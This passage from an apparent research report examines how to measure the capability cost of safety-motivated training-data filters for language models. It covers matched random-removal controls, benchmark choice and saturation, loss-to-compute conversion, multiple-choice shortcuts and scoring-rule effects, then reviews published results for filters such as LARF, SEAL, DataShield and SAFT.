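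The same problem affects the attack success rates that they did measure, since training on fewer examples can by itself weaken refusals less. The other filters in their test provide a rough check because each removed the same number of examples. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca, GradSafe lowered the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 by only 3.5 points, compared with about 29 points for DataShield. The smaller dataset therefore probably accounts for only a little of DataShield's improvement. GradSafe is an imperfect stand-in for random removal, though, because the examples it rated riskiest in this dataset were safer than average, and removing them may have raised the rate.

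Chen and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the size effect in their August 2025 experiment on pretraining data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that it contained as many examples as the unfiltered one. The difference between the two models then depends on how useful the removed documents were compared with their replacements. They found no significant drop on harmless tasks, which suggests that a developer with plenty of spare text can filter it without much loss. The unfiltered model may still have learned something from the removed documents. A company that fine-tunes a model on 10,000 of its own customer conversations may have no larger pool to draw on, so its filtered model would also be affected by having less training data.

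*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) matched the total number of tokens by training the filtered models on some of their text more than once. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% from the final phase. If these documents were of average length, the model needed about 1.09 passes over the rest of the main dataset. Without a control model trained on data with as many documents removed at random, we can't tell whether a loss comes from what the missing documents contained or from having fewer documents. Repeating so little text probably makes little difference, but a fine-tuning filter that removes a fifth of the data requires more repetition.

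The model with replacement documents was trained with a filter that removed 4.96% of the data in the final training phase. It averaged 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered model on four general benchmarks, while the model with the stricter filter and no replacements averaged 0.5 points lower than the unfiltered model. The replacements may have helped, but the two filters also removed different amounts of data.

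Replacing the removed examples with new ones is a sensible way to build a model, but it can hide how much capability was lost to filtering. Suppose a filter lowers a score from 66 to 63, and 2,000 well-written new examples bring it back to 66. The measured loss is zero, even though the developer could have added the new examples without filtering anything. To find the content effect, the developer should add the same new examples to the random-removal control and compare that model with the filtered one. The developer should also compare scores for each skill, since gains from new programming examples could keep the average steady while the loss of medical explanations makes the model worse at medicine.

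## Which benchmarks are used, and what can each of them show?

Comparing a well-matched pair of models can show the damage from filtering only if some test questions depend on what the filter removed. Developers therefore need such questions in their benchmark suite, the set of tests they run on every model they compare. The table lists the tests that appear most often in this literature, with the number of questions developers normally score.

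| Ability | Benchmark | Questions | Answer format | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | HumanEval | 164 | short Python function, run against test cases | 0% |
| Medical research | PubMedQA | 1,000 | yes, no or maybe | 33% |
| Competition mathematics | MATH | 5,000 | worked solution with a final answer | about 0% |
| Broad knowledge | MMLU | 14,042 | 4 options | 25% |
| Broad knowledge, harder | MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to 10 options | about 10% |
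| Postgraduate science | GPQA | 448 (198 in the "Diamond" subset) | 4 options | 25% |
| Grade-school mathematics | GSM8K | 1,319 | worked solution ending in a number | about 0% |
| Assorted reasoning puzzles | BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 6,511 | options or a short answer | varies by task |
| Reasoning about long stories | MuSR | 756 | 2 to 5 options | 20–50% by task |
| Everyday common sense | HellaSwag | 10,042 | 4 possible continuations | 25% |
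| Physical common sense | PIQA | 1,838 | 2 options | 50% |
| Following a passage | LAMBADA | 5,153 | the passage's last word | about 0% |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 541 | free text, checked by a program | low |
| Open-ended answers | any set of prompts | the tester's choice | free text, graded by a model | none |
| Wrongful refusal | XSTest | 250 harmless, 200 harmful | free text, judged as answer or refusal | none |

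### What the tests measure

The most direct test is the task that the customer fine-tuned the model for. Li and colleagues used HumanEval for models trained on programming data, PubMedQA for medical data and MATH for mathematical data, and reported each score alongside an attack success rate. HumanEval is so small that one problem is worth 0.6 points, so a one-point loss is less than two problems. MATH has 30 times as many problems, each labeled with a difficulty from 1 to 5, so a developer can score the hardest ones separately.

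In PubMedQA, the model reads the summary of a medical study and answers a question about it with yes, no or maybe. The correct answer is "yes" for about 55% of the questions, so a model that always answers yes scores far above the 33% expected from random guessing. The one-word format also makes PubMedQA a poor test of filters that remove long answers, because a model could become worse at explaining a treatment and still get the same score.

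MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to virology, and has become the standard check for damage to a model's general capabilities. It is a sensible choice for testing a pretraining filter. But models learn most facts in pretraining, so an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that a fine-tuning filter did no damage. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are harder, but they are also mostly multiple-choice.

GSM8K, BBH and MuSR put more weight on reasoning. A model usually has to write out several steps to solve a GSM8K problem, so the test covers some of the longer answers that these filters remove. HellaSwag, PIQA and LAMBADA need no written answer, so they can't show whether a model's writing has become less detailed. The tester usually compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible endings, or checks whether it predicts the right word. LAMBADA tests whether a model keeps track of context, using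 passages whose last word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage.

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as writing a minimum number of words or an exact number of bullet points. This makes it unusually relevant to a filter that discards long lists. It doesn't measure the quality of the content, so a model can meet the length requirement with padding.

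To test content, developers need open-ended questions and a grader. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 rate answers to common medical questions for relevance, coherence and correctness. As a control, they used Alpaca prompts with the medical ones removed. Open-ended questions are the format closest to what a fine-tuning filter removes, but the scores are harder to interpret. Model graders tend to favour longer answers, so they may mark a filtered model down for brevity even if its answers are equally correct. Singh (2026) also points out in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that a loss of a fifth of a point on a five-point scale has no agreed meaning. A developer would have to decide in advance what such a loss means in terms of the grading instructions.

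XSTest measures whether a model mistakenly refuses harmless requests, a side effect that the other tests miss. Its 250 harmless prompts sound dangerous, like a question about how to kill a computer process, and its 200 harmful prompts resemble them. A filter that preserves a model's refusals may also preserve the mistaken ones, which the harmless prompts would reveal. The harmful prompts show whether a model avoids mistaken refusals only by answering everything. LARF uses harmless instructions of this type to choose its layer, so a developer testing LARF should check that none of them also appear in the test.

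### Arranging tests by distance from what was removed

For a filter that targets knowledge, a layered suite tests the target domain, the adjacent domain and distant domains. Scores should fall in the target domain and stay level in distant ones. Scores in the adjacent domain show how precise the filter was.

O'Brien and colleagues built two of these layers by splitting MMLU. Their target test was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions that can stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. For the adjacent domain, they used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, which cover legitimate knowledge that a model should keep. They excluded virology and medical genetics because both overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio, so a drop in those scores would have been hard to classify. The remaining 53 subjects served as the distant domains.

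The split matters because the adjacent group is small. High-school and college biology together have 454 questions, about 3% of MMLU. If a filter lowered the score on them by ten points, the model would get 45 more questions wrong, but its overall MMLU score would fall by only 0.3 points. A developer who published only the overall score would probably call that no loss. The small size also makes the adjacent score much less precise than the distant one, which is based on about 13,000 questions.

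Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar arrangement. Their target was knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used MMLU's chemistry and biology questions as the adjacent test, and prose, code, mathematics and MMLU as a whole as the distant tests. These layers overlap because the full MMLU includes chemistry and biology, so O'Brien and colleagues' split is cleaner. Rathi and Radford had four layers: medicine, biology, other science and engineering, and everything else. They counted virology and medical genetics as medicine, so the same questions can belong to different layers depending on the filter.

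A filter for safety-degrading examples doesn't target a particular subject, but developers can still order the tests by how closely they resemble the removed examples. For LARF, tests with long, open-ended answers would be the most similar and multiple-choice tests of facts the least. If scores drop less on the less similar tests, the missing examples are a likely cause. If every score drops by the same amount, a better first guess is a mismatch in training length, prompt format or scoring.

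### Loss and perplexity

Benchmarks record whether an answer is right, which discards much of what a model's output reveals. A finer measure is the model's loss on held-out text, meaning text that was not in its training data:

loss = average over the tokens of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual token)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Loss changes smoothly as a model improves, and every token contributes to it, so it can show differences between models that are too weak to answer exam questions.

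Rathi and Radford measured loss separately on medical articles from PubMed, biology articles from bioRxiv, and general articles from arXiv and PhilPapers. They had a language model remove medical documents from the other two collections, then removed stray medical tokens. Otherwise, even a perfect filter would have seemed to harm the model's performance on biology wherever a biology article mentioned a treatment.

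Their filter acted directly on the tokens used to compute the training loss, so they worried that loss would overstate how well it removed a capability. They therefore also ran multiple-choice and open-ended tests on their largest models. Fine-tuning filters raise a related problem. If the held-out examples come from the full dataset, about a fifth of them will resemble the ones the filter removed. The filtered model will predict these less well even if its only change is a preference for shorter answers. If the held-out examples come from the filtered dataset, the test leaves out the examples that might reveal a lost capability. It is better to measure loss separately on examples like those removed and examples like those kept, and to check any increase against a test of whether the model answers correctly.

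### Converting a loss into training compute

An increase in loss from 2.50 to 2.55 means little to most readers. Rathi and Radford translate such increases into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. They train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot loss against compute with both axes on a logarithmic scale, where the points fall close to a line. From this plot they read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss:

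compute slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute lowers an unfiltered model's loss by 5%, and that a filtered model has a loss of 2.55 where an unfiltered one trained with the same compute has 2.50. The filtered model's loss is only 2% higher, but an unfiltered model could reach 2.55 with about 41% of the compute, a slowdown of about 2.4 times. A small difference in loss can therefore be equivalent to wasting more than half of the training compute. Rathi and Radford used the same conversion to get their headline figure, a 7000-fold slowdown in medicine.

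The method requires a series of unfiltered models, which takes a lot of compute in pretraining. An equivalent for fine-tuning that takes less compute would be to train models on random subsets of different sizes and find the size that matches the filtered model's performance. If a model trained on the 8,000 examples that survived the filter does only as well as one trained on 6,000 random examples, the filter has lowered performance as much as losing another 2,000 average examples would. This is easier to interpret than a fraction of a point on a benchmark, and the random-removal control already provides one of the models needed.

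### Rescaling accuracy above chance

To measure a change relative to guessing, Chen and colleagues subtract the chance level from both models' accuracies:

relative score = (accuracy with filter − chance) ÷ (accuracy without filter − chance)

Filtering lowered accuracy on the weapons-related test from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points, which is the reported 33% reduction. The same 2.9-point drop is 8.6% of the original score.

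The correction is reasonable, but it makes a drop of the same number of points look larger on a hard test than on an easy one. A drop of 2.9 points from 85% would be a reduction of only 4.8%. A chart of relative scores could therefore show a large reduction in dangerous knowledge beside a small reduction in useful knowledge when both had fallen by the same number of points. Rescaling also magnifies uncertainty. Chen and colleagues give a margin of ±0.4 points for each accuracy, which becomes roughly ±5 or 6 percentage points on the 33% figure.

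For prose and code they measured perplexity, where lower is better, and turned it into a score that points the same way:

relative score = 2 − (perplexity with filter ÷ perplexity without filter)

If perplexity rises from 10 to 10.2, the score is 0.98. A score of 1 means no change in either perplexity or accuracy, but a score of 0.98 does not mean an equal loss in both. As the compute example suggests, a 2% rise in perplexity could take a lot of extra compute to make up.

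### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A test is most sensitive when the model gets about half of the questions right. Item response theory, a statistical model of test-taking, shows why. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

probability correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose a filter lowers ability by 0.2 on this scale. Accuracy falls from 50% to 45% on questions the model used to get right half the time, but only from 97% to 96.4% on very easy questions and from 2% to 1.6% on very hard ones. The same drop in ability therefore lowers accuracy by five points on questions of middling difficulty and by about half a point on the easiest and hardest.

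Small models often score at the floor, the bottom of a benchmark's range. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller unfiltered models did too poorly on multiple-choice tests to show whether filtering had any effect. Even their largest model did poorly on the relevant tests until they switched to training text with more educational content. Singh, who compared compressed models with their originals, chose a model with three billion parameters over one with a billion because the smaller one could solve hardly any GSM8K problems. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the floor in their target domain by training until their model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, so that the score had room to fall.

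A model can also score near the floor because it hasn't been trained on the test's format. Rathi and Radford's models scored 23% on held-out multiple-choice questions before they were trained to answer questions in that format, and 66% afterwards. Much of the needed knowledge was presumably in the models already, but a comparison made before this training would have missed any loss of that knowledge.

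At the other end is the ceiling, where models get nearly everything right. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

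An index near 1 means the five models are practically indistinguishable. The index was at least 0.7, a range labeled high or very high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Keeping the test questions secret didn't seem to lower the index, and neither did asking for open-ended answers.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated each test as though it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so MMLU's 14,042 questions count as about 118. If the five best models all scored around 90% on a test that size, a gap of 2.3 points between first and fifth would be labeled "high". When they used the actual numbers of questions instead, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category. A benchmark saturated by this definition may still detect a one-point loss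 between two closely matched models.

Several tests in the table are too easy for the strongest models of 2026. Akhtar and colleagues give HumanEval as an example of rapid saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several frontier models exceed 90% on MMLU, and that a 500-problem selection from MATH shows the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 have no published score on either. Developers may omit a test for other reasons, such as cost, but recent reports favour harder tests, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. GPQA Diamond will soon be too easy too, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had already passed 90% on it by the end of 2025.

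It is less clear whether BBH is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that remain unsaturated despite long use, but their index relies on public leaderboards, which often lack the newest models. A wide gap between first and fifth place may only mean that the fifth-place model is old.

Most published filter experiments use models much smaller than frontier models, and their scores are still well below the maximum. Li and colleagues' control models, trained after random removal, scored between 53% and 72% on HumanEval, about 76% on PubMedQA, and between 21% and 37% on MATH. These tests could therefore show a loss in those models. A company would learn very little from them about a filter for a frontier model, which might solve nearly every problem with or without the removed examples.

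Saturated tests may still be useful if researchers look at how a model reaches its answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this with questions that the three best models of an earlier half-year had all answered correctly. The study gave a judge model only correct solutions to these questions, then used its judgments to predict how well newer models would do on harder ones. When the judge compared solutions in pairs, the squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as able as the average older one. Scoring solutions one at a time was not reliably better than that assumption.

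A developer could also use paired judging to compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, but there isn't yet enough evidence to rely on the result. In mathematics and science, paired judging failed to beat the simple assumption in four of the ten half-year periods tested. The models in that experiment were also separate releases, which probably differ far more than two copies of one model fine-tuned on overlapping data. If the filter has made solutions shorter, a judge might mistake the change in style for a change in ability.

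### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

Models can often pick the right option on a multiple-choice question without knowing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25%. When they gave three language models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If the models had been guessing at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

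A shortcut can hide a loss of knowledge because it still works after the knowledge is gone. The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained with the stricter of their two filters still got 49% of the 405 shortcut questions right, about twice the chance level, but only 35% of the other 868. Its overall score of 40% therefore overstates how much of the subject it knew.

The shortcut questions still helped to show the effect of filtering. The unfiltered model scored 73% on them and 43% on the rest, and filtering lowered the first score by 24 points and the second by less than nine. Knowing some biology probably helps a model recognise a plausible option, even without the question. Removing these questions gives a better estimate of what a model knows, but it may also remove some that are good at detecting a change.

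A filter that removes long answers from the fine-tuning data might weaken the length shortcut, a model's preference for the longest option. The model's score would then fall without any loss of knowledge. A developer can check for this by comparing how often models trained with and without the filter pick the longest option when it is wrong.

Another remedy is to hide the options from the model. In a cloze test, the tester presents the question alone, calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, adjusting for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This prevents the model from comparing options or eliminating weak ones. The test doesn't work for questions with answers like "all of the above", and O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 questions for reasons like this. Their filtered models scored near chance on the rest, but above chance on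 the multiple-choice version.

Training a model on one format can also change its scores on apparently unrelated tests. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, its LAMBADA score rose from 51.9% to 61.6% and its MMLU score fell by two points. The filtered model's scores changed in much the same way. A filter that alters the mix of formats in a fine-tuning dataset could therefore change a benchmark score for reasons unrelated to the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

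### When the scoring rule changes the result

A program that grades free text must first find the answer. GSM8K's usual format puts the final number after four hash signs, and a widely used testing program has two rules for extracting it. The strict rule accepts only that exact format, while the flexible rule also accepts others. Singh found that a small Qwen model often wrote a dollar sign before the number, which the strict rule does not allow. The strict rule rejected 617 of 1,000 responses, of which 336 were correct. A more tolerant rule raised accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same output.

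Other settings also affect scores. In a smaller trial with the same model, Singh turned off the chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 47.5% on 200 GSM8K problems but rose from 41.5% to 46% on 400 MMLU questions. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may be less sensitive, but the shifts are several times the size of the losses developers hope to rule out.

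Using the same rule for both models does not fully solve the problem, because a filter can change how a model writes its answers. Suppose the model trained on all the data solves 57 of 100 problems but puts a dollar sign in 34 of the correct answers. The strict rule marks those 34 wrong, so the model scores 23%. The filtered model solves 50, but its training data had fewer answers with dollar signs, so it writes one in 20 of its correct answers and scores 30%. The filtered model appears seven points better when it is actually seven points worse. Developers can catch this by scoring the same responses under both rules, counting how many responses from each model the program could not read, and reading a sample of the ones it marked wrong.

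## What losses have published tests found?

Most published tests of fine-tuning filters have found little or no loss of capability. On questions with a checkable answer, models trained on filtered data score about as well as models trained on data with examples removed at random. When a judge compares open-ended answers, models trained without a tenth or a fifth of the data usually score less than three points below models trained on all of it, and sometimes score higher. Pretraining filters target a subject, and the losses they cause tend to be in neighbouring subjects.

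### Questions with a checkable answer

Li and colleagues compared LARF with random removal on programming, medical and mathematical data, removing 2,000 of 10,000 examples each time. They measured safety with DirectHarm4. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Model | Capability test | Score, random removal | Score, LARF | Attack success, random removal | Attack success, LARF |
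|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HumanEval | 53.05% | 53.05% | 28.00% | 22.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | PubMedQA | 76.5% | 76.8% | 29.25% | 28.75% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 21.22% | 21.34% | 18.75% | 18.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 62.50% | 62.80% | 14.50% | 10.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PubMedQA | 76.5% | 76.8% | 11.00% | 10.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 28.36% | 29.02% | 14.50% | 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HumanEval | 71.95% | 72.56% | 37.50% | 31.50% |
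| Qwen2.5 7B | PubMedQA | 75.7% | 75.2% | 25.75% | 20.50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 36.77% | 36.74% | 26.25% | 25.50% |

The LARF models scored higher than their controls in six of the nine comparisons, the same in one and lower in two. Scores rose by 0.2 points on average, and the largest drop was half a point, for Qwen2.5 on PubMedQA. The attack success rate fell by 2.7 points on average.

That safety benefit depended heavily on the dataset. Filtering the programming data lowered the attack success rate by four to six points. Filtering the mathematics data lowered it by less than a point for two models and not at all for Llama 3.1. The mathematics results are weak evidence that an effective filter leaves mathematical ability intact, because this filter hardly lowered the attack success rate on that dataset. Li and colleagues also give only one overall MATH score per model, which could hide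 a loss on the hardest problems.

Li and colleagues report that every method they tested stayed within 1% of the control, but two of the three filters in the experiment had scores that differed from it by more than one point. LARF's largest difference was 0.66 points. With Bi-Anchoring, the HumanEval score was 1.83 points below the control for Llama 3 (51.22% against 53.05%), 1.83 points above it for Qwen2.5 (73.78% against 71.95%) and 1.52 points above it for Llama 3.1. SEAL's MATH score for Llama 3.1 was 1.08 points above the control. A gap of 1.83 points on HumanEval is three problems out of 164, which may well be noise.

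SEAL and Bi-Anchoring also made some models less safe without affecting their capability scores. After training on PubMedQA, Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 11% with random removal, 18% with SEAL and 20.5% with Bi-Anchoring. Its accuracy stayed within a point of the control with both methods.

For Llama 3 on HumanEval, the control, LARF and SEAL all scored 53.05%, or 87 problems solved. Such ties would be unsurprising if the experiment's light training had barely changed how the models write programs.

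In their July 2026 DataShield paper, Wu and colleagues found slightly larger differences, all in their filter's favour. They removed a fifth of the examples from CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset, and from MathInstruct, a set of worked maths solutions. They fine-tuned four models on each filtered dataset and compared them with random-removal controls.

| Model | HumanEval, random removal | HumanEval, DataShield | GSM8K, random removal | GSM8K, DataShield |
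|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 51.9% | 53.7% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1% | 46.2% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.2% | 63.5% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.8% | 58.2% | 76.6% | 77.4% |

The filtered models scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 points on average. Those trained on the programming data also had attack success rates on HEx-PHI that were 8 to 13 points lower than the controls'. If the gains are real, the examples that DataShield removed were less useful than average for these tests.

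Neither study published scores on these tests for models trained on all the data, so the total capability cost is unknown.

### Open-ended answers

Researchers often score open-ended answers by win rate. A judge model picks the better of two models' answers to the same instruction, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Shen and colleagues compared every model with one fine-tuned on all the data, so a win rate below 50% indicates a loss of capability. They took the test instructions from SlimOrca, a general collection with answers written by GPT-4, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

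| Model and fine-tuning data | Share removed | Win rate, random removal | Win rate, SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, about a fifth of the data potentially unsafe | 20% | 50.8% | 53.9% |
| Merlinite-7B, same data | 20% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, harmless data | 10% | 48.8% | 49.8% |

In the first two rows, filtering improved the models. The removed material included many exchanges in which people tried to provoke unsafe answers, and these probably did little to prepare a model to follow SlimOrca's ordinary instructions. But removing examples at random improved Merlinite-7B, which is derived from Mistral-7B, nearly as much, so most of its improvement came from training on less of this dataset. The test may also have favoured SEAL, because its ranker learned from a trusted dataset that was another part of SlimOrca.

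The last row is a better guide to what happens with ordinary data. Shen and colleagues used harmless examples from OpenOrca, the larger collection from which SlimOrca derives, and used Alpaca as the trusted dataset. SEAL's win rate was 0.16 points below parity. They attribute this slight loss to the smaller dataset, which is consistent with the larger loss of 1.25 points after random removal.

The safety gains on this harmless data were also modest. When the judge compared answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, SEAL won 52.6% of the time and the random-removal model won 53.5%. SEAL did better on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection, winning 52.0% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the random-removal model.

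Wu and colleagues also used SlimOrca, but their judge, GPT-4o, compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. They trained four models separately on Alpaca and Dolly and removed a fifth of the data with each filter. The table shows averages over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | Win rate on SlimOrca | Capability cost (points) | Attack success on HEx-PHI |
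|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 68.1% | – | 43.5% |
| Random removal | 66.5% | 1.7 | 38.3% |
| DataShield (Wu and colleagues) | 67.7% | 0.4 | 12.0% |
| LARF | 66.2% | 2.0 | 21.4% |
| SEAL | 65.7% | 2.4 | 26.0% |
| Bi-Anchoring | 65.4% | 2.8 | 26.0% |

A model that had gained nothing from fine-tuning would win about half of its comparisons, so training on all the data gave these models a lead of about 18 points. LARF's two-point loss is about a ninth of that lead, and DataShield's loss is about a fortieth.

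LARF, SEAL and Bi-Anchoring all caused larger losses than random removal, which suggests that the examples they removed were more useful than average. The LARF result differs from Li and colleagues' results, in which the filtered models matched or slightly beat their controls. The type of test may explain the difference. GPT-4o had to consider factual coverage and completeness, so it would penalise a model that had stopped giving detailed answers. In one comparison printed by Wu and colleagues, the fine-tuned model won because its sentence about a footballer also named a stadium and a manager. HumanEval and PubMedQA give no credit for such details.

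DataShield's small loss is less certain than the averages suggest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the loss was 0.4 or 0.5 points in all eight combinations. Wu and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the same outputs from two of the models. The loss was between 0.2 and 0.5 points in three of the four combinations. For Phi-3-medium trained on Dolly, however, it was 3.6 points, nine times the loss measured with GPT-4o, and the filtered model also did worse than the random-removal control (64.9% against 66.2%).

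Wu and colleagues' finer filter, which excludes only the risky pieces of an answer, lowered capability scores by about one point, more than twice the loss from deleting whole examples. The average attack success rate was almost the same (14.9% with the finer filter against 15.1%). The larger loss may be because the filter sometimes excluded the information requested.

Choi and colleagues measured helpfulness by how closely a model's answers to harmless questions resembled reference answers. They used BLEURT, a trained model that estimates similarity of meaning, and ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order in both texts. Both scores run roughly from 0 to 1. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on five versions of a 3,000-example dataset, with 10% to 30% of the examples labelled harmful.

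| Share of harmful examples | BLEURT, all data | BLEURT, SAFT | ROUGE-L, all data | ROUGE-L, SAFT | Harmful answers, all data | Harmful answers, SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.508 | 0.516 | 0.151 | 0.148 | 35.2% | 27.6% |
| 15% | 0.507 | 0.498 | 0.154 | 0.150 | 37.3% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.151 | 0.148 | 39.4% | 29.1% |
| 25% | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.151 | 0.145 | 39.9% | 28.8% |
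| 30% | 0.504 | 0.526 | 0.150 | 0.147 | 40.9% | 29.6% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that SAFT makes models safer without making them less helpful. BLEURT rose in four of the five cases, which supports this, but ROUGE-L fell in all five, by 2% to 4% of its original value. ROUGE-L also fell in all five after random removal of data, so the smaller dataset is a likely cause if the loss is real.

On 3,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection, both measures rose with SAFT, BLEURT from 0.462 to 0.484 and ROUGE-L from 0.094 to 0.107. Even these gains are hard to interpret for users, because neither measure checks whether an answer is correct, and a good answer in different words can score badly. The measures also respond weakly to large changes in the data. BLEURT was 0.511 after training on only harmless examples and 0.504 when 30% of the examples were harmful.

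The June 2026 DataShield paper by Zhang and colleagues reports some of the largest safety gains in this literature but no capability scores for its filtered models. Filtering the Alpaca training data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from 61.75% to 26.75%. A filter that changes behaviour this much is a good candidate for a capability test.

### Pretraining filters and neighbouring subjects

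Chen and colleagues trained models using several thresholds for removing weapons-related text from the pretraining data, and plotted the change in harmful knowledge against the change in each useful ability. Each curve shows how much of that ability a developer loses for a given reduction in harmful knowledge.

In a comparison of candidate filters, filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. The chosen filter caused no apparent harm to prose, code, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology across the thresholds. Mathematics results were noisier, with scores better at some thresholds and worse at others. If the filter were removing useful mathematics, one would expect scores to fall steadily as the threshold became stricter.

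At a threshold of 0.939, the score on the weapons-related test fell 2.9 points, and none of the useful abilities fell significantly. These results come from a medium-sized model.

A filter's accuracy at classifying documents poorly predicted its effect on the trained model. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with a written description of harmful content, had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. But adding the prompted classifier as a further step slightly increased the model's knowledge of weapons, while the fine-tuned classifier alone reduced it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

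O'Brien and colleagues built their stricter filter from a list of terms that a language model had extracted from papers related to biological threats. The filter removed every document with at least two of these terms. The list includes words as common as "pathogen", so the filter must also have removed many documents about ordinary biology.

The paper reports no observed degradation in unrelated abilities, and the scores mostly support this. The strict filter lowered MMLU from 44.9% to 43.2% and PIQA from 76.4% to 75.7%, while HellaSwag (55.8% unfiltered, 55.9% filtered) and LAMBADA barely changed. The model with replacement documents scored 44.8% on MMLU, 76.9% on PIQA and 55.8% on HellaSwag, and it scored seven points higher than the unfiltered model on LAMBADA.

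The rise in the LAMBADA score accounts for nearly all of the model's 1.8-point lead in the four-test average. Extra training on multiple-choice documents also raised that score, so it seems to depend strongly on the mix of training text. The higher average therefore doesn't show that filtering made the model more capable in general.

The strict filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU amounts to about 240 questions. High-school and college biology can't explain all of it, because they have only 454 questions combined and the model would have had to lose more than half of them. Some of the loss may be in other subjects that share the filter's vocabulary, such as virology, genetics and medicine, and some may be noise. The model lost about 13 points on WMDP-Bio, the target test.

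Rathi and Radford's experiment shows most clearly how the loss shrinks for subjects further from the one being filtered. Their models lost a great deal of ability in medicine, a little in biology, and none in more distant subjects.

There are two reasons to expect a loss in the adjacent domain, biology. First, a classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary of the subject it is meant to detect, so it wrongly removes more biology than history. A better classifier, or a finer filter such as Rathi and Radford's token filter, reduces this part of the loss. Second, medical texts also teach biology, so removing them would cause some loss even with a perfect classifier. An article on diabetes, for example, explains what insulin does, and a model trained without such articles has fewer chances to learn it.

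### Stricter thresholds and larger models

Only a few fine-tuning studies show how capability changes as a filter removes more data. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Merlinite-7B on either 80% or 20% of the examples. They chose the examples using rankers trained with two smaller models, Pythia-2.8B and Phi-3-mini. The table gives the gain in win rate over training on all the data.

| Selection method | Share kept | Gain on SlimOrca (points) | Gain on safety tests (points) |
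|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SEAL, Pythia ranker | 80% | 4.8 | 15.7 |
| SEAL, Phi-3 ranker | 80% | 5.8 | 19.1 |
| Random | 20% | 2.9 | 15.2 |
| SEAL, Pythia ranker | 20% | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| SEAL, Phi-3 ranker | 20% | 3.3 | 14.2 |

Keeping 20% of the data instead of 80% lowered the SlimOrca gain by 2.1 points with random selection, 2.5 points with the Phi-3 ranker and only 0.1 points with the Pythia ranker. All these models still beat the model trained on the full dataset, so SlimOrca is an unusual case in which less training helped.

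In the safety results, training on a random 20% of the examples works about as well as training on the 20% that SEAL selects. SEAL's advantage is that it reaches this level of safety while keeping 80% of the data, which would matter a lot for a dataset whose examples are mostly useful.

Choi and colleagues also varied their threshold. At the strictest setting they discarded more than half of the data, which lowered the share of harmful answers to 26.3%, and BLEURT stayed above 0.50. BLEURT scores change little when the data changes, so this result doesn't rule out a loss.

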